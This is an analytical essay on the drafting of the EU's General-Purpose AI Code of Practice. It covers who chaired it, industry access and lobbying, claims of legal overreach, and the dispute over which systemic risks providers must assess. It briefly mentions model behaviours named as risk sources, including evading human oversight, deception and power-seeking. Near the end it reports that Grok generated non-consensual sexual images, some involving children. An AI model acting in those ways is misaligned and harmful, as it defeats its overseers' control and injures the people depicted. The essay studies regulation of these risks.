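Article 56 requires the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes of practice. The first code had to cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55 and be ready by 2 May 2025. If there was no adequate code by 2 August, the Commission could write common rules itself. Peukert thinks this threat gave companies a good reason to take part, since the Commission's rules might have been much more burdensome.

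Following a harmonised standard gives a company a presumption of conformity, but following the Code does not. Under Article 53, a company "may rely on" the Code to demonstrate compliance until a standard exists, but the Commission can still find that the company broke the law. Several commentators overlooked this difference. Kutterer and Karathanasis write that signatories get a presumption of conformity, and Caroli expected the Code to have similar effects under another name. Peukert's narrower reading fits the text better, because Article 53 uses the word "presumption" only for standards.

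Signing still has practical advantages. The Commission has said it will mostly check whether signatories keep their commitments, and it may take those commitments into account when setting a fine. A provider that doesn't sign must show that it complies by "alternative adequate means" and can expect more requests for information. These advantages may last for some time, since the Commission had not yet requested a standard for GPAI models when Peukert wrote.

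The Act is unclear about how a code acquires this effect. It refers to an "approved" code, but Article 56(6) contains two procedures. In one, the AI Office and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assess whether the code is adequate. In the other, the Commission approves the code through an implementing act (a formal decision on how to apply a law) and gives it "general validity" across the EU. During the drafting, the Commission made conflicting statements about which procedure applied. Eight days after the Code appeared, the Commission chose the first in its guidelines, so an assessment of adequacy is enough.

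The Act doesn't define "general validity" either. Kutterer and Karathanasis compare it to German labour law, under which the state can extend a collective agreement to employers who never signed it. Peukert similarly thinks that a generally valid code would become the only way to demonstrate compliance, even for non-signatories. Because that would turn a voluntary text into something close to legislation, he would reserve general validity for a code that has proved itself and has no adequate alternative.

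### How the drafting worked

The AI Office at first planned to prepare the Code in private. Caroli reports that, after considerable public and political pressure, the Office opened the process to anyone eligible and appointed outside experts to lead it.

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites participants and opens a consultation, which receives 427 submissions |
| 30 September 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people attend the first plenary, held online |
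| 14 November 2024 | First draft, 36 pages |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, 66 pages |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, in four documents |
| 2 May 2025 | The Act's deadline passes without a final text |
| 10 July 2025 | Final text, in three chapters |
| 1 August 2025 | The Commission and the AI Board publish their assessments that the Code is adequate |

To take part, companies had to show that they operated in the EU or planned to. Civil society groups needed a presence there and a legitimate interest, while academics needed only relevant expertise. Participants then chose among four working groups. One covered transparency and copyright, which concern all GPAI providers. The other three covered models with systemic risk: one on identifying and assessing the risks, one on reducing them by technical means, and one on managing them within a company. Peukert points out that this arrangement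 did not follow the Act's structure, since it combined two unrelated duties in one group and divided Article 55 among three.

After each draft, the chairs discussed it with participants in online meetings, read written comments, and met separately with the providers. They also reported to the AI Board and to a working group of the European Parliament. The first draft drew 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). Participants had two weeks to write them, and the chairs published a second draft, almost twice as long, three weeks after the deadline.

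At that speed the chairs can't have weighed every comment at length. External consultants helped them. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory and the German group LobbyControl, cites insiders who said the consultants reviewed or summarised some of the written input before it went into the drafting.

Counts of the participants differ. The Commission usually refers to about 1,000, which matches attendance at the first plenary. Corporate Europe Observatory reports that the AI Office approved nearly 400 organisations. Gustavo Gil Gasiola's *The GPAI Code of Practice* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) gives more than 1,400 stakeholders. Some of these figures probably count organisations and others individuals, and none shows how many people did more than observe.

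### Who signed

As soon as the text was final, the Commission invited providers to sign it. Peukert counts 26 companies that did, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral from France and Aleph Alpha from Germany. Two of the European signatories had lobbied against binding rules in 2023. Meta had announced in February 2025, months before the text was final, that it would not sign.

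Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The Act expressly allows a partial signature only when a provider whose models pose no systemic risk leaves out the safety rules. The Commission accepted xAI's signature anyway, but said the company would have to prove its compliance on transparency and copyright in some other way. Peukert concludes that there are three codes in practice. He doubts that the Court of Justice will ever rule on the matter, because companies benefit from the choice and so have no reason to sue.

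The Commission also promised some leniency to encourage signatures. Gasiola describes an informal one-year grace period, during which the AI Office would treat signatories who fell short of some commitments as acting in good faith. The Commission gave up little by promising this, because it had no formal powers to enforce the GPAI rules that year.

The AI Office used nearly the same procedure for a second code, on labelling AI-generated content. More than 180 organisations had signed it by the end of July 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The labelling rules apply to many more companies, so the larger number doesn't mean the second code was more popular.

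### The thirteen chairs and vice-chairs

The AI Office chose the chairs and vice-chairs, who were unpaid, from experts who had applied. The Commission published their biographies on the day of the first plenary, and IEU Monitoring (2024) reproduced them.

| Working group | Name | Field | Place of work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transparency and copyright | Nuria Oliver (co-chair) | AI research | ELLIS Alicante, Spain |
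| | Alexander Peukert (co-chair) | Law | Goethe University Frankfurt, Germany |
| | Rishi Bommasani | AI research and policy | Stanford, US |
| | Céline Castets-Renard | Law | University of Ottawa, Canada |
| Risk assessment | Matthias Samwald (chair) | AI research | Medical University of Vienna, Austria |
| | Marta Ziosi | AI governance | Oxford, UK |
| | Alexander Zacherl | Systems design | Independent |
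| Technical mitigation | Yoshua Bengio (chair) | Computer science | Université de Montréal, Canada |
| | Daniel Privitera | AI policy | KIRA Center, Germany |
| | Nitarshan Rajkumar | AI research and policy | Cambridge, UK |
| Internal governance | Marietje Schaake (chair) | Politics and technology policy | Stanford, US |
| | Markus Anderljung | AI governance | GovAI, UK |
| | Anka Reuel | Computer science | Stanford, US |

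Of the people who led the drafting groups, only Peukert and Castets-Renard, who were responsible for copyright, were lawyers. No lawyer led the three groups on systemic risk, which had to give practical meaning to a legal definition that specialists read in at least three ways. These groups depended on the AI Office for legal advice.

Eight of the thirteen worked at institutions outside the EU, as Peukert also notes, although he lists three vice-chairs from Stanford when there were one chair and two vice-chairs. The choice was controversial even before the names were public. According to Digital Watch's *Academics to shape EU GPAI Code of Practice*, three influential members of Parliament questioned the timing and the leaders' international expertise. Yet ten of the thirteen came from EU member states. Reuel is German and was studying at Stanford, and Schaake is Dutch and had spent ten years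 in the European Parliament. The affiliations reflect where people who study advanced AI find work more than any foreign control over the Code.

At least five of the nine people who led the safety groups had ties to the AI safety field. Anderljung worked at GovAI and had co-written *Frontier AI Regulation*. Rajkumar co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, and Zacherl helped build its research team. Bengio chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, and Privitera was its lead writer. The count leaves out Ziosi, who was studying standards for frontier AI but had also worked on algorithmic bias, and Samwald, whose research includes making AI systems safe and reliable. None of the nine was mainly a scholar of fundamental rights. Bommasani, in the transparency group, was the lead author of the Stanford paper on foundation models.

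Haas expected experts to gain lasting influence by taking posts inside administrations. The chairs' posts were temporary, but they gave the chairs control of the draft, which advisers rarely get. That control is much better evidence of access than a submission to a consultation or a similar phrase in a recital. But it doesn't prove that the chairs got what they wanted, because they needed a text that companies would sign and the Commission would accept.

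Peukert knows of no other EU instrument of this kind that the institutions handed over to independent experts in a similar way. Companies and their associations write GDPR codes themselves. The leader of a standards committee prepares drafts but has to find a consensus. The chairs of the Code had no such obligation and, according to Peukert, adopted some rules that many or even most participants rejected. Three governments had asked for self-regulation, but most of the people who drafted the Code were academics.

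### Lawyers' drafting and researchers' drafting

By the third draft, the sections of the Code had come to differ in style and format. Peukert describes the copyright section, which he and Castets-Renard drafted, as dense and legalistic. The safety section was 61 pages long and included drawings, a glossary, summaries of changes, an appendix classifying the risks, and material for possible future recitals. It also recommended that the AI Office review the Code regularly. The transparency section had a form for providers to fill in.

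The copyright section relied on concepts that courts already use. The third draft required providers to make "reasonable efforts" to obtain information about third-party datasets, and the final chapter takes its definition of technical protection measures, such as paywalls, from a 2001 directive. Lawyers can write briefly when they use such concepts because readers can look up the rest. The safety section's drafters had few established concepts to use, so they explained their terms and reasoning, much as researchers do in a paper. They also expected parts of the text to become outdated, whereas lawyers usually try to write rules that will last, though they too provide for reviews.

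This fits the idea of two professional cultures, but there are other explanations. EU copyright law is decades old, but nobody had written detailed rules for systemic risks from AI models before, so lawyers would also have needed more pages for them. Two people wrote the copyright section, while nine people from three working groups wrote the safety section. The AI Office had planned to appoint someone to coordinate all the drafts but never did, and a good editor could have removed much of the difference in style.

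Because the groups wrote separate texts, it was natural to publish them as separate chapters, which made it easier for xAI to sign one chapter without signing the other two.

### The AI Office, and what the chairs may not reveal

The AI Office had a large part in the work, although the experts' names are on the front pages. It wrote the questions for the consultation, set the timetable, selected the chairs, gave them legal advice and worked with them constantly on consistency. The Commission's copyright unit sometimes took part. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* describes the AI Office's role as "pivotal" and presents it mainly as a service to the participants.

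The AI Office also kept some questions for itself. Article 56 mentions the public summary of training data as a matter for codes of practice, but the AI Office wrote the template for that summary alone, after showing participants its preliminary ideas once. As a result, every GPAI provider has to use the template, while the Code binds only its signatories. In a box in the Code's second draft, the AI Office pointed out that the Act already defines systemic risk, and suggested that the chairs' thoughts on the subject might fit better in the Office's own guidelines. Peukert takes the box as a sign of disagreement about the Code's proper scope. He also writes that the Commission did not always embrace how the chairs drafted.

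Peukert gives no details, and probably can't. All the chairs signed a declaration that forbids them to disclose the drafting process without the AI Office's written approval until 10 July 2030, five years after the Code was published. He therefore relied on public documents and his general experience. The published drafts show what changed between versions, but not whether a chair, a company or an official asked for each change. The AI Office expects to revise the Code at least every two years, so it will probably change before the chairs can speak freely about how the first version was drafted.

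The declaration may have had a good purpose, because chairs will speak less freely if they expect the press to report their remarks. But five years is a long time for a text that its signatories already have to follow, and the AI Office, itself one of the parties, decides on any exceptions.

### Did the Code go beyond the Act?

In December 2024, the law firm Freshfields told clients in *EU AI Act unpacked #19* that the first draft introduced obligations that were not in the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach", and Google and Microsoft argued in confidential papers that it went beyond the Act's scope.

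In *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), the legal scholar Martin Ebers developed the objection with examples from the third draft. One was a commitment to have outside evaluators assess a model with systemic risk before its release. Article 55 requires providers to evaluate such models, including by trying to make them misbehave, but doesn't require outside evaluators. The others concerned copyright. Providers would have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether crawlers had respected websites' instructions when collecting the data, and to reduce the risk that products built on their models would repeatedly produce infringing content. Ebers argued that the Commission could not approve a code with such additions, because an implementing act can't add to a law, though he did not say that the rules themselves were bad.

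The Code is voluntary, and a provider can comply with the Act in another way. But Ebers expected the Code to shape how the Commission interprets the Act, whether or not a provider signs. Peukert, who defends the process, agrees that the Code became part of EU law once it was assessed as adequate.

A better reply is that specifying a general duty always adds something to it. The Act requires an evaluation, and somebody has to decide who carries it out, when, and how thoroughly. Outside evaluation is one way to prevent a company from assessing its own model, so it can count as a detail of the existing duty. The rule on infringing products is harder to defend, because it concerns what a provider's customers do with the model. The final Code kept both rules in some form. The Commission hasn't given the Code general validity, so Ebers's constitutional argument hasn't applied so far. It would matter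 much more if the Commission did.

Ebers also complained that academics without legal expertise were leading the work. But two of his three examples come from the section that two law professors wrote, so more lawyers might not have prevented the problem. He was mistaken that Parliament had no input. The chairs presented their work to the AI Board on 10 December 2024 and to members of Parliament the next day, according to the European Commission. Ebers had a stronger case about the member states, since the AI Board mostly watched and no national authority was operating yet to take part.

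### Who had access to the chairs

In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" the model developers. The makeup of the first plenary seems to support this. According to CSIS, 4% of participants represented model providers and 21% represented industry, while academics and individual experts made up more than two-thirds. Unless these categories overlap, civil society groups, authors, publishers and everyone else made up less than a tenth.

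But the participants never voted, so their numbers did not determine the code's contents. The providers also had their own workshops with the chairs in each round. Caroli predicted after the first draft that the most important exchanges would happen there, because the providers would have to carry out the rules.

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said the companies invited to the workshops had privileged access. By their account, fifteen of those companies, nearly half, were from the United States. Other participants could attend the working groups but could not unmute themselves or write in a chat. They submitted questions in advance, voted on them, and responded to speakers with emojis. The AI Office usually considered the ten most popular questions, though some sources said it avoided controversial ones. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft.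 Dinah van der Geest of the free-expression group Article 19 said organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. Reporters Without Borders left the process.

Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*, reports that the Commission denied that companies had better access. The Commission had promised providers special workshops in its invitation, so it can only have meant that these weren't an unfair advantage. Peukert defends the workshops openly. Under Article 56(3), providers may "participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society, academics and others may only "support the process". He also argues that only providers have to comply, only they can sign, and they know the technology best. He adds that the chairs were free to meet anyone who asked.

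These are good reasons for holding the workshops, but they don't justify all of the AI Office's conduct. It had promised to share the minutes with all participants but, according to the campaigners' sources, never did. Publishing them would have done the providers little harm, except that others could have answered their arguments. An open offer of meetings also favours those with staff to attend them, and some civil society groups relied on one or two people to follow the whole process.

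Access seems to have become more unequal near the end of the drafting. On 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few large American companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. Paul Nemitz had recently retired as a senior Commission official, and Amin Oueslati worked at The Future Society, which had taken part in the debate over the Act, so both were well informed but not neutral. They argued that the Commission had come to measure the Code's success by how many big companies signed it, which let companies weaken it by threatening not to sign. Euronews reported that the American government added to the pressure with a letter opposing the Code. According to CAIDP's *EU Faces High-Stakes Battle Over AI Code*, more than 40 academics and civil society organisations, including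 the Nobel laureates Daron Acemoglu and Geoffrey Hinton, had warned on 25 June against giving in.

The third draft is the best public evidence of whether access changed the text. The second draft had required "due diligence" on the copyright status of datasets from third parties, which Google and Microsoft had opposed. The third required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information. It also moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of mandatory risks to an optional one, as both companies had asked in identical wording. Corporate Europe Observatory concludes that the lobbying worked. That is plausible, but the chairs also had a legal reason to soften the copyright rules, which Ebers thought went further than the law allowed even in their weaker form. Writers' organisations thought the same rules gave them too little protection.

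The consultants' ties to technology companies were a separate worry. The AI Office had hired the French firm Wavestone, the Italian firm Intellera and the Brussels think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Wavestone helped French companies adopt Microsoft's AI assistant and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belongs to Accenture, which sells generative AI services, and CEPS's paying members included the largest technology companies. The two campaign groups complained to the European Ombudsman in June 2025, but Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom they consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. When hundreds of comments arrive within two weeks, the way they are summarised may determine which ones the chairs notice.

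### A complaint with no obvious addressee

Peukert's main criticism of the process is that nobody is clearly accountable for the result. The chairs drafted the Code, the companies signed it, and the Commission and the AI Board found it adequate. No one controlled all three steps, and there was no formal vote. Because the last two steps took only three weeks, he infers that the final text already respected everyone's red lines.

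The Act requires providers to document how much energy their models use, including in development, but the Code seems to excuse them in certain circumstances, such as when data are missing. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, tried to get this corrected. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *EU lawmaker files complaint over AI Act's energy disclosure application* that Lagodinsky thinks the exemption breaks the law by requiring less than the Act does.

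Lagodinsky asked the Commission to bring the Code into line and then give it general validity. The Commission answered that it could only decide whether the Code as a whole was adequate. The chairs had finished their work in July 2025. In February 2026 the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry. According to her office's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*, she asked the Commission to explain why it could not assess individual parts of the Code and how it would decide whether to give the Code general validity.

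## The four named risks and the dispute over fundamental rights

Every draft of the Code listed systemic risks that providers of the most capable models would have to assess. The list had six entries in November 2024 and four by March 2025. Large-scale discrimination, the most disputed entry, was among those removed. The Act could not settle the dispute because it covers only risks "specific to" the capabilities of the most advanced models, and lawyers disagree about what that phrase means.

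### The lists, draft by draft

The first draft listed six risks, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control; the automated use of models for AI research; persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. Some were broad. Manipulation, according to another firm, Gilbert + Tobin, included lost trust in the media and the "homogenisation or oversimplification of knowledge". DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code* adds that the draft left room for further risks, such as those to public health.

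The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have required signatories to treat five risks as systemic, including "large-scale, illegal discrimination". It made automated AI research part of an entry called "loss of human oversight". A second list contained risks that signatories would only have had to consider, such as invasions of privacy, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. The third draft moved discrimination to an optional appendix, which also included these harms.

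| Risk | First draft, November 2024 | Second draft, December 2024 | Third draft, March 2025 | Final Code, July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cyber offence | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| CBRN | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Loss of control | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Automated AI research | Named | Part of loss of oversight | No separate entry | No separate entry |
| Manipulation | Named | Named | Named | Named |
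| Discrimination | Named | Named | Optional | Under a broad type only |
| Privacy, child abuse material, intimate images | Not among the six | To be considered | Optional | Under a broad type only |
| Environmental harm | Not among the six | To be considered | Omitted | Under a broad type only |

Discrimination therefore stopped being a named risk on 11 March 2025. Privacy and intimate images had never been named risks, but a commitment to consider these other harms became a suggestion. Critics who complained that spring of a "downgrading" were thus fully right only about discrimination.

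The wording of the discrimination entry had been in dispute from the start. The Centre for Democracy and Technology, which would defend the entry three months later, criticised it in comments on the first draft (CDT, 2024). It objected to the word "large-scale" because companies might then neglect discrimination against small minorities, and to "illegal" because nobody yet knew how discrimination law would apply to these models.

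### Why discrimination came off the list

In the third draft, the chairs acknowledged that the harms on the optional list were serious but considered them "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They mentioned the Act's rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the DSA and the Digital Markets Act (DMA). According to their critics, the chairs had two more reasons: they had come to read the Act as covering only risks that result from high-impact capabilities, and they wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used.

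The Act had not changed since December. In the second draft, the chairs had published their considerations for choosing the named risks, and the first was that a risk be specific to high-impact capabilities. They evidently thought then that discrimination qualified. But the entry attributed discrimination to "model propensities", meaning what a model tends to do, while the Act's definition mentions only capabilities, meaning what a model can do. The entry on manipulation, by contrast, referred expressly to high-impact capabilities. A company lawyer could therefore use the draft itself to argue for taking discrimination off the list, and Google and Microsoft had both asked for its removal.

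This can't be the whole explanation, because loss of oversight also depends on what a model tends to do, and it stayed on the list. The second draft's examples of that risk included evading human oversight and a tendency to "deceive". A better reason for treating the two risks differently is that a model must be very capable to escape its operators' control, while even a crude one can reject job applicants unfairly.

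### Where the four risks came from

The second draft also contains the best evidence of where the entries came from. The chairs looked for risks that major international documents recognised, that a model's provider could assess, and that companies or scientists had already shown how to assess, at least in part. The documents they consulted included the G7's code of conduct for AI developers, reports from the UN and the OECD, and the interim version of the international scientific report on AI safety, which Yoshua Bengio chaired. The last criterion favoured AI safety researchers, who had spent several years developing tests for the dangers they worried about.

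The entry on CBRN risks follows Recital 110 of the Act, which mentions lower barriers to developing weapons. The entry draws on research into "uplift", which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. The entry on cyber offence uses terms from computer security research: finding vulnerabilities automatically, writing code that exploits them, and carrying out attacks on a larger scale.

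Of the four named risks, loss of control comes most clearly from AI safety research. The second draft's list of risk sources included misalignment with human intent, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and "power-seeking", all terms from that field. By 2025 companies were doing much of the research. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), a commentary by the company that runs the main website for sharing AI models, complained that the chairs' evidence for loss of control came mostly from commercial developers.

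Manipulation has a more mixed origin. The second draft's examples, election interference and distorted public debate, resemble risks the DSA already required platforms to assess. Researchers at AI companies had also been studying how persuasive models could become. OpenAI's safety framework of December 2023 tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN, persuasion and model autonomy. These closely match the Code's four, and the chairs cited the framework in an explainer accompanying the third draft. Together, these are good evidence that the framework influenced the Code, though OpenAI and the chairs could also have drawn on the same research.

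The full international report on AI safety, published in January 2025, discusses all four risks. But it classes bias as a malfunction of AI, alongside loss of control, and uses the term "systemic risks" only for the effects of widespread use, such as damage to privacy, the environment and the labour market. None of these effects is among the Code's four risks, although Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups and the report's lead writer was a vice-chair.

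### A survey that included discrimination

Researchers from AI safety organisations sometimes included discrimination among the risks they considered. On 14 November 2024, the day the first draft appeared, Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues published *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, which reported a survey of 76 experts. The researchers came from the Future of Life Institute, GovAI, KU Leuven and Stanford. One was Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair of the Code's transparency group, though a footnote states that the work began before his appointment and was unrelated to it.

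The researchers gathered possible safety measures from the literature. Fifteen people rated an early list of 37 before a workshop in California in June 2024, and the researchers then settled on 27. They asked experts in AI safety, critical infrastructure, democratic processes, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks, or discrimination and bias whether each measure would reduce four risks taken from Recital 110, and eight measures stood out. The four risks were disruption of critical sectors, damage to democratic processes, CBRN risks, and harmful bias and discrimination.

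| Measure | Experts who expected it to work, from the lowest to the highest of the four risks |
| --- | --- |
| Reporting incidents and sharing security information | 70–91% |
| Assessing risks before release | 70–86% |
| Independent audits before release | 62–87% |
| Protecting whistleblowers | 66–75% |
| Outside review of a company's testing | 63–83% |
| Internal risk governance, such as a chief risk officer | 59–79% |
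| Red lines set by a third party | 51–78% |
| Filtering inputs and outputs | 51–84% |

A majority expected each of these measures to reduce discrimination as well as the other risks, and at least 91% thought each of the 27 measures technically feasible. These findings weaken the argument that a model's provider can do little about discrimination and must leave it to customers.

But these opinions are not evidence that the measures work. The experts had to assume that the law required each measure, that companies carried it out well, and that competent regulators supervised them. About 31 of the 76 worked in academia and 30 in non-profits, but only six in industry. The survey did not cover whether discrimination is specific to advanced models, which was the legal question the chairs faced.

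### The protests of spring 2025

A week after the third draft, the Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT) published a detailed critique, *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025). CDT pointed out that the Act's definition of systemic risk mentions fundamental rights and that Recital 110 lists harmful bias and threats to privacy. The Act also requires providers to report serious incidents, which can include breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and lets the Commission write its own rules if a technical standard doesn't sufficiently address those rights. CDT argued that it would be odd if a code of practice could neglect them.

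On 25 March, the press reported that people who had negotiated the Act had written to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology. They included Parliament's negotiators from several parties and representatives of the former Spanish presidency of the Council. *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a letter to Virkkunen supporting them, contains the best available account of their argument. Its signatories included the Ada Lovelace Institute, the children's rights group 5Rights, the European Writers' Council and Article 19, which campaigns for freedom of expression and of the press. Reporters Without Borders, another press-freedom group, left the drafting process.

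According to this letter, the legislators had confirmed that a systemic risk is significant because of its reach or its foreseeable negative effects, and that the chairs had no reason to narrow the concept further. Negotiators are well placed to say what they meant to agree, but a court would give more weight to the text that Parliament and the Council adopted. The quotation from the legislators' letter also omits the disputed phrase, "specific to the high-impact capabilities".

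The civil society groups' strongest argument concerned what providers would do in practice. In the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signatories commit to "selecting" the risks that deserve further assessment. The groups objected that this let providers choose those risks instead of investigating to identify them. If a provider didn't select discrimination, the outside assessors it hired wouldn't have to examine that risk, because their task covered only the risks the provider had identified. The provider could also withhold information about discrimination from the businesses building on the model.

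They were less convincing when they relied on the international report on AI safety. The letter quotes the report's statement that several harms, including biased outputs, privacy violations and intimate images made without consent, are "already well established". That is a good reason to regulate these harms, but if older models already cause them, it is harder to argue that they are specific to the newest models. CDT similarly cited the report's treatment of privacy and environmental harm as systemic risks, though the report uses that term differently from the Act.

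The Future Society, which had taken part in the 2023 debate over compute thresholds, also signed the letter, so at least one organisation was concerned about both frontier models and rights.

### Whether other laws fill the gap

Suppose a small company builds a career-advice chatbot on one of the most capable models, and the chatbot steers women towards lower-paid jobs. The Act's rules for recruitment software probably don't apply, because the chatbot doesn't select anyone for a job. CDT pointed to this kind of gap to dispute the chairs' claim that other laws were enough.

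Even the provider of a high-risk product has to manage only risks that it can reasonably reduce through the product's design or by giving users technical information. These may not include a bias in somebody else's model. The Act separately requires fundamental-rights impact assessments for some high-risk systems, but only from public authorities and certain private bodies.

CDT found similar limits in the other laws. The GDPR covers personal data, but it was still unclear how it applied to trained models, and European data protection authorities had said they would decide case by case. The DSA requires risk assessments only from very large platforms and search engines. The DMA applies only to designated gatekeepers and doesn't require them to assess fundamental rights. Neither the DSA nor the DMA would be likely to cover the makers of the career chatbot.

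In a statement reproduced in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the chairs and vice-chairs responsible for safety wrote that they had drafted the final text for about 5 to 15 providers. They considered the link to the most advanced capabilities the core of the Act's definition, and asked the Commission to state clearly that providers' duties covered only risks specific to the frontier.

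The principle behind this is sensible. If hundreds of smaller models cause a harm as much as large ones do, it would be strange to make only a dozen large developers assess it. Employers must also obey ordinary discrimination law whichever model they use. Leaving a risk off the Code's list does not remove the duty that the Act itself imposes, as the preamble to the third draft acknowledged.

But the argument from other laws was weaker than the argument from the definition. It depended on the Act's rules for high-risk systems taking effect soon, and the EU has since postponed the rules for recruitment systems. It also left the problem to the businesses that used the models, which would receive little information about it. CDT noted that the third draft required providers to document how they looked for bias in their training data but didn't require them to pass this information on to those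 businesses.

CDT also argued that some discrimination comes from advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but judged it more harshly. If that pattern holds, greater capability can increase the risk, which is what the chairs' reading requires. One dialect is a narrow basis for a rule about all discrimination, but the finding shows that the chairs could not exclude the whole category.

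Hugging Face, by contrast, wanted to shorten the mandatory list. It accepted cyber offence as a concrete risk that developers could measure, but wanted the other three removed, at least until the first review. It cited a study that found no immediate risk from language models in biology, saw no convincing evidence that better models had much to do with online misinformation, and considered loss of control closer to science fiction than to a plausible hazard. It argued that large companies could produce some sort of result for such risks, while small open developers depended on methods that scientists had agreed on.

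Its objection about cost still has merit, but its factual claims were about the models of early 2025, which were much less capable and less autonomous than today's. The lack of an agreed test is a poor reason to ignore a danger that could be catastrophic. The same reasoning would also have excluded discrimination, since specialists disagree about how to measure it.

### Appendix 1 and the way back through Measure 2.1

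The final Code moved partway back towards the critics' position. Appendix 1 begins with five broad types of risk, taken from the Act's definition: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, gives examples that include major accidents and harm to democratic processes. The appendix then describes what makes a risk systemic and which features of a model can cause one. It specifies the four risks only at the end, in Appendix 1.4: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation.

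Measure 2.1 requires providers to assess the appendix's four specified risks in every case. They must also list other risks their model could pose, drawing on all five broad types, and decide which of these are systemic. Environmental harm, which CDT found missing from the third draft, is now among the examples to consider.

A provider has to include discrimination in hiring on its list of possible systemic risks, because it is a risk to fundamental rights. It then checks the risk against the "essential" characteristics in Appendix 1.2, which repeat the conditions in the Act's definition of systemic risk. Other characteristics, such as how fast the harm occurs, how hard it is to reverse and how much it depends on the model's reach, only contribute to the decision. If the provider's tests show no more bias than in older models, it can conclude that the risk isn't systemic and assess it no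 further. It can't do that with the risk from biological weapons, because the Code already classifies that risk as systemic.

Identifying risks has large consequences because everything else in the safety chapter depends on it. A provider must analyse each systemic risk it identifies, decide how much of that risk is acceptable and add safeguards if the model exceeds that level, but it doesn't have to do any of this for a risk left out at the start.

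Hacker and colleagues call the result a "fundamental rights gap". They describe the appendix as a compromise between people who wanted to focus on extreme dangers and people who were equally concerned about harms already affecting vulnerable groups. In their view the compromise favours the first group, because the four specified risks come mostly from AI safety and address fundamental rights only to a limited extent, under manipulation. They accept that Measure 2.1 still allows risks to fundamental rights to be considered, but doubt that providers or the AI Office will use it much.

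The appendix gives some support to their view that large-scale discrimination is a systemic risk, since it lists discrimination both as an example of a risk and as a model tendency that can cause such risks. They are right that a provider can't ignore it. But being on the list of things to consider doesn't establish that a risk is systemic, and the appendix repeats the Act's disputed word "specific" without clarifying what it means.

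Environmental harm may pass the test more easily. Hacker and colleagues argue that the most advanced models use disproportionate amounts of energy and water, particularly "reasoning" models that compute for a long time before they answer. The harm therefore increases as models become more advanced, as the Act seems to require. A provider could reply that the harm comes from building and running a capable model, not from its capabilities, and the Code doesn't settle the question.

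### Dobbe's objection

The chairs and most of their critics assumed that a provider can learn a lot about a risk by examining its model. Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology disputed this in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) in February 2025, a month before the third draft. Dobbe works in system safety, a branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from the interaction of machines, people and organisations. His paper responded to the international report on AI safety, but he also applied his argument to the Code.

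Dobbe mainly argues that safety is a property of a whole system, while a single component can be reliable on its own. An AI weather forecast may often be wrong and still be safe to use in aviation, because pilots receive current measurements and are trained for sudden changes. A facial recognition program may do great harm despite being almost perfectly accurate if a government uses it to persecute a minority. Testing either one alone would give the wrong answer about its safety. Dobbe concludes that "safe general-purpose AI" is a contradiction in terms, because nobody can specify the setting in which such a model has to be safe.

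He also criticised the separation of technical safeguards and company governance into different working groups, because accidents often happen where the two meet.

If Dobbe is right, adding discrimination to the four named risks would have achieved less than the rights groups hoped. A bias test on a model can't show whether an employer will treat applicants fairly, since that depends on the job, the other candidates and whether a person reviews the ranking. This partly supports the chairs' view that such harms belong with the rules for finished products. But Dobbe also warns that software becomes more dangerous when the people who build it are far from those who understand its use. A recruitment company can't correct a bias in a model it can't inspect, so the model's provider still has to check for it.

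Dobbe's argument is less persuasive for weapons. Whether a model's instructions lead to an attack also depends on the attacker's skill, money and laboratory, but often only the developer can stop the model from giving those instructions. The final chapter partly addresses his concern. Under its recitals, providers are to consider the software around a model and the computing power available to it. The recitals also mention cooperating with the companies that build on the model and consulting people it may affect, but providers still don't control most of the setting that Dobbe cares about.

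### Grok

Less than a year after the Code appeared, Grok generated sexual images of people without their consent, including some involving children. Hacker and colleagues write that Grok had industrialised sexual harassment. The case is a useful test of the Code's list of named risks because Grok's developer, xAI, had signed the safety and security chapter.

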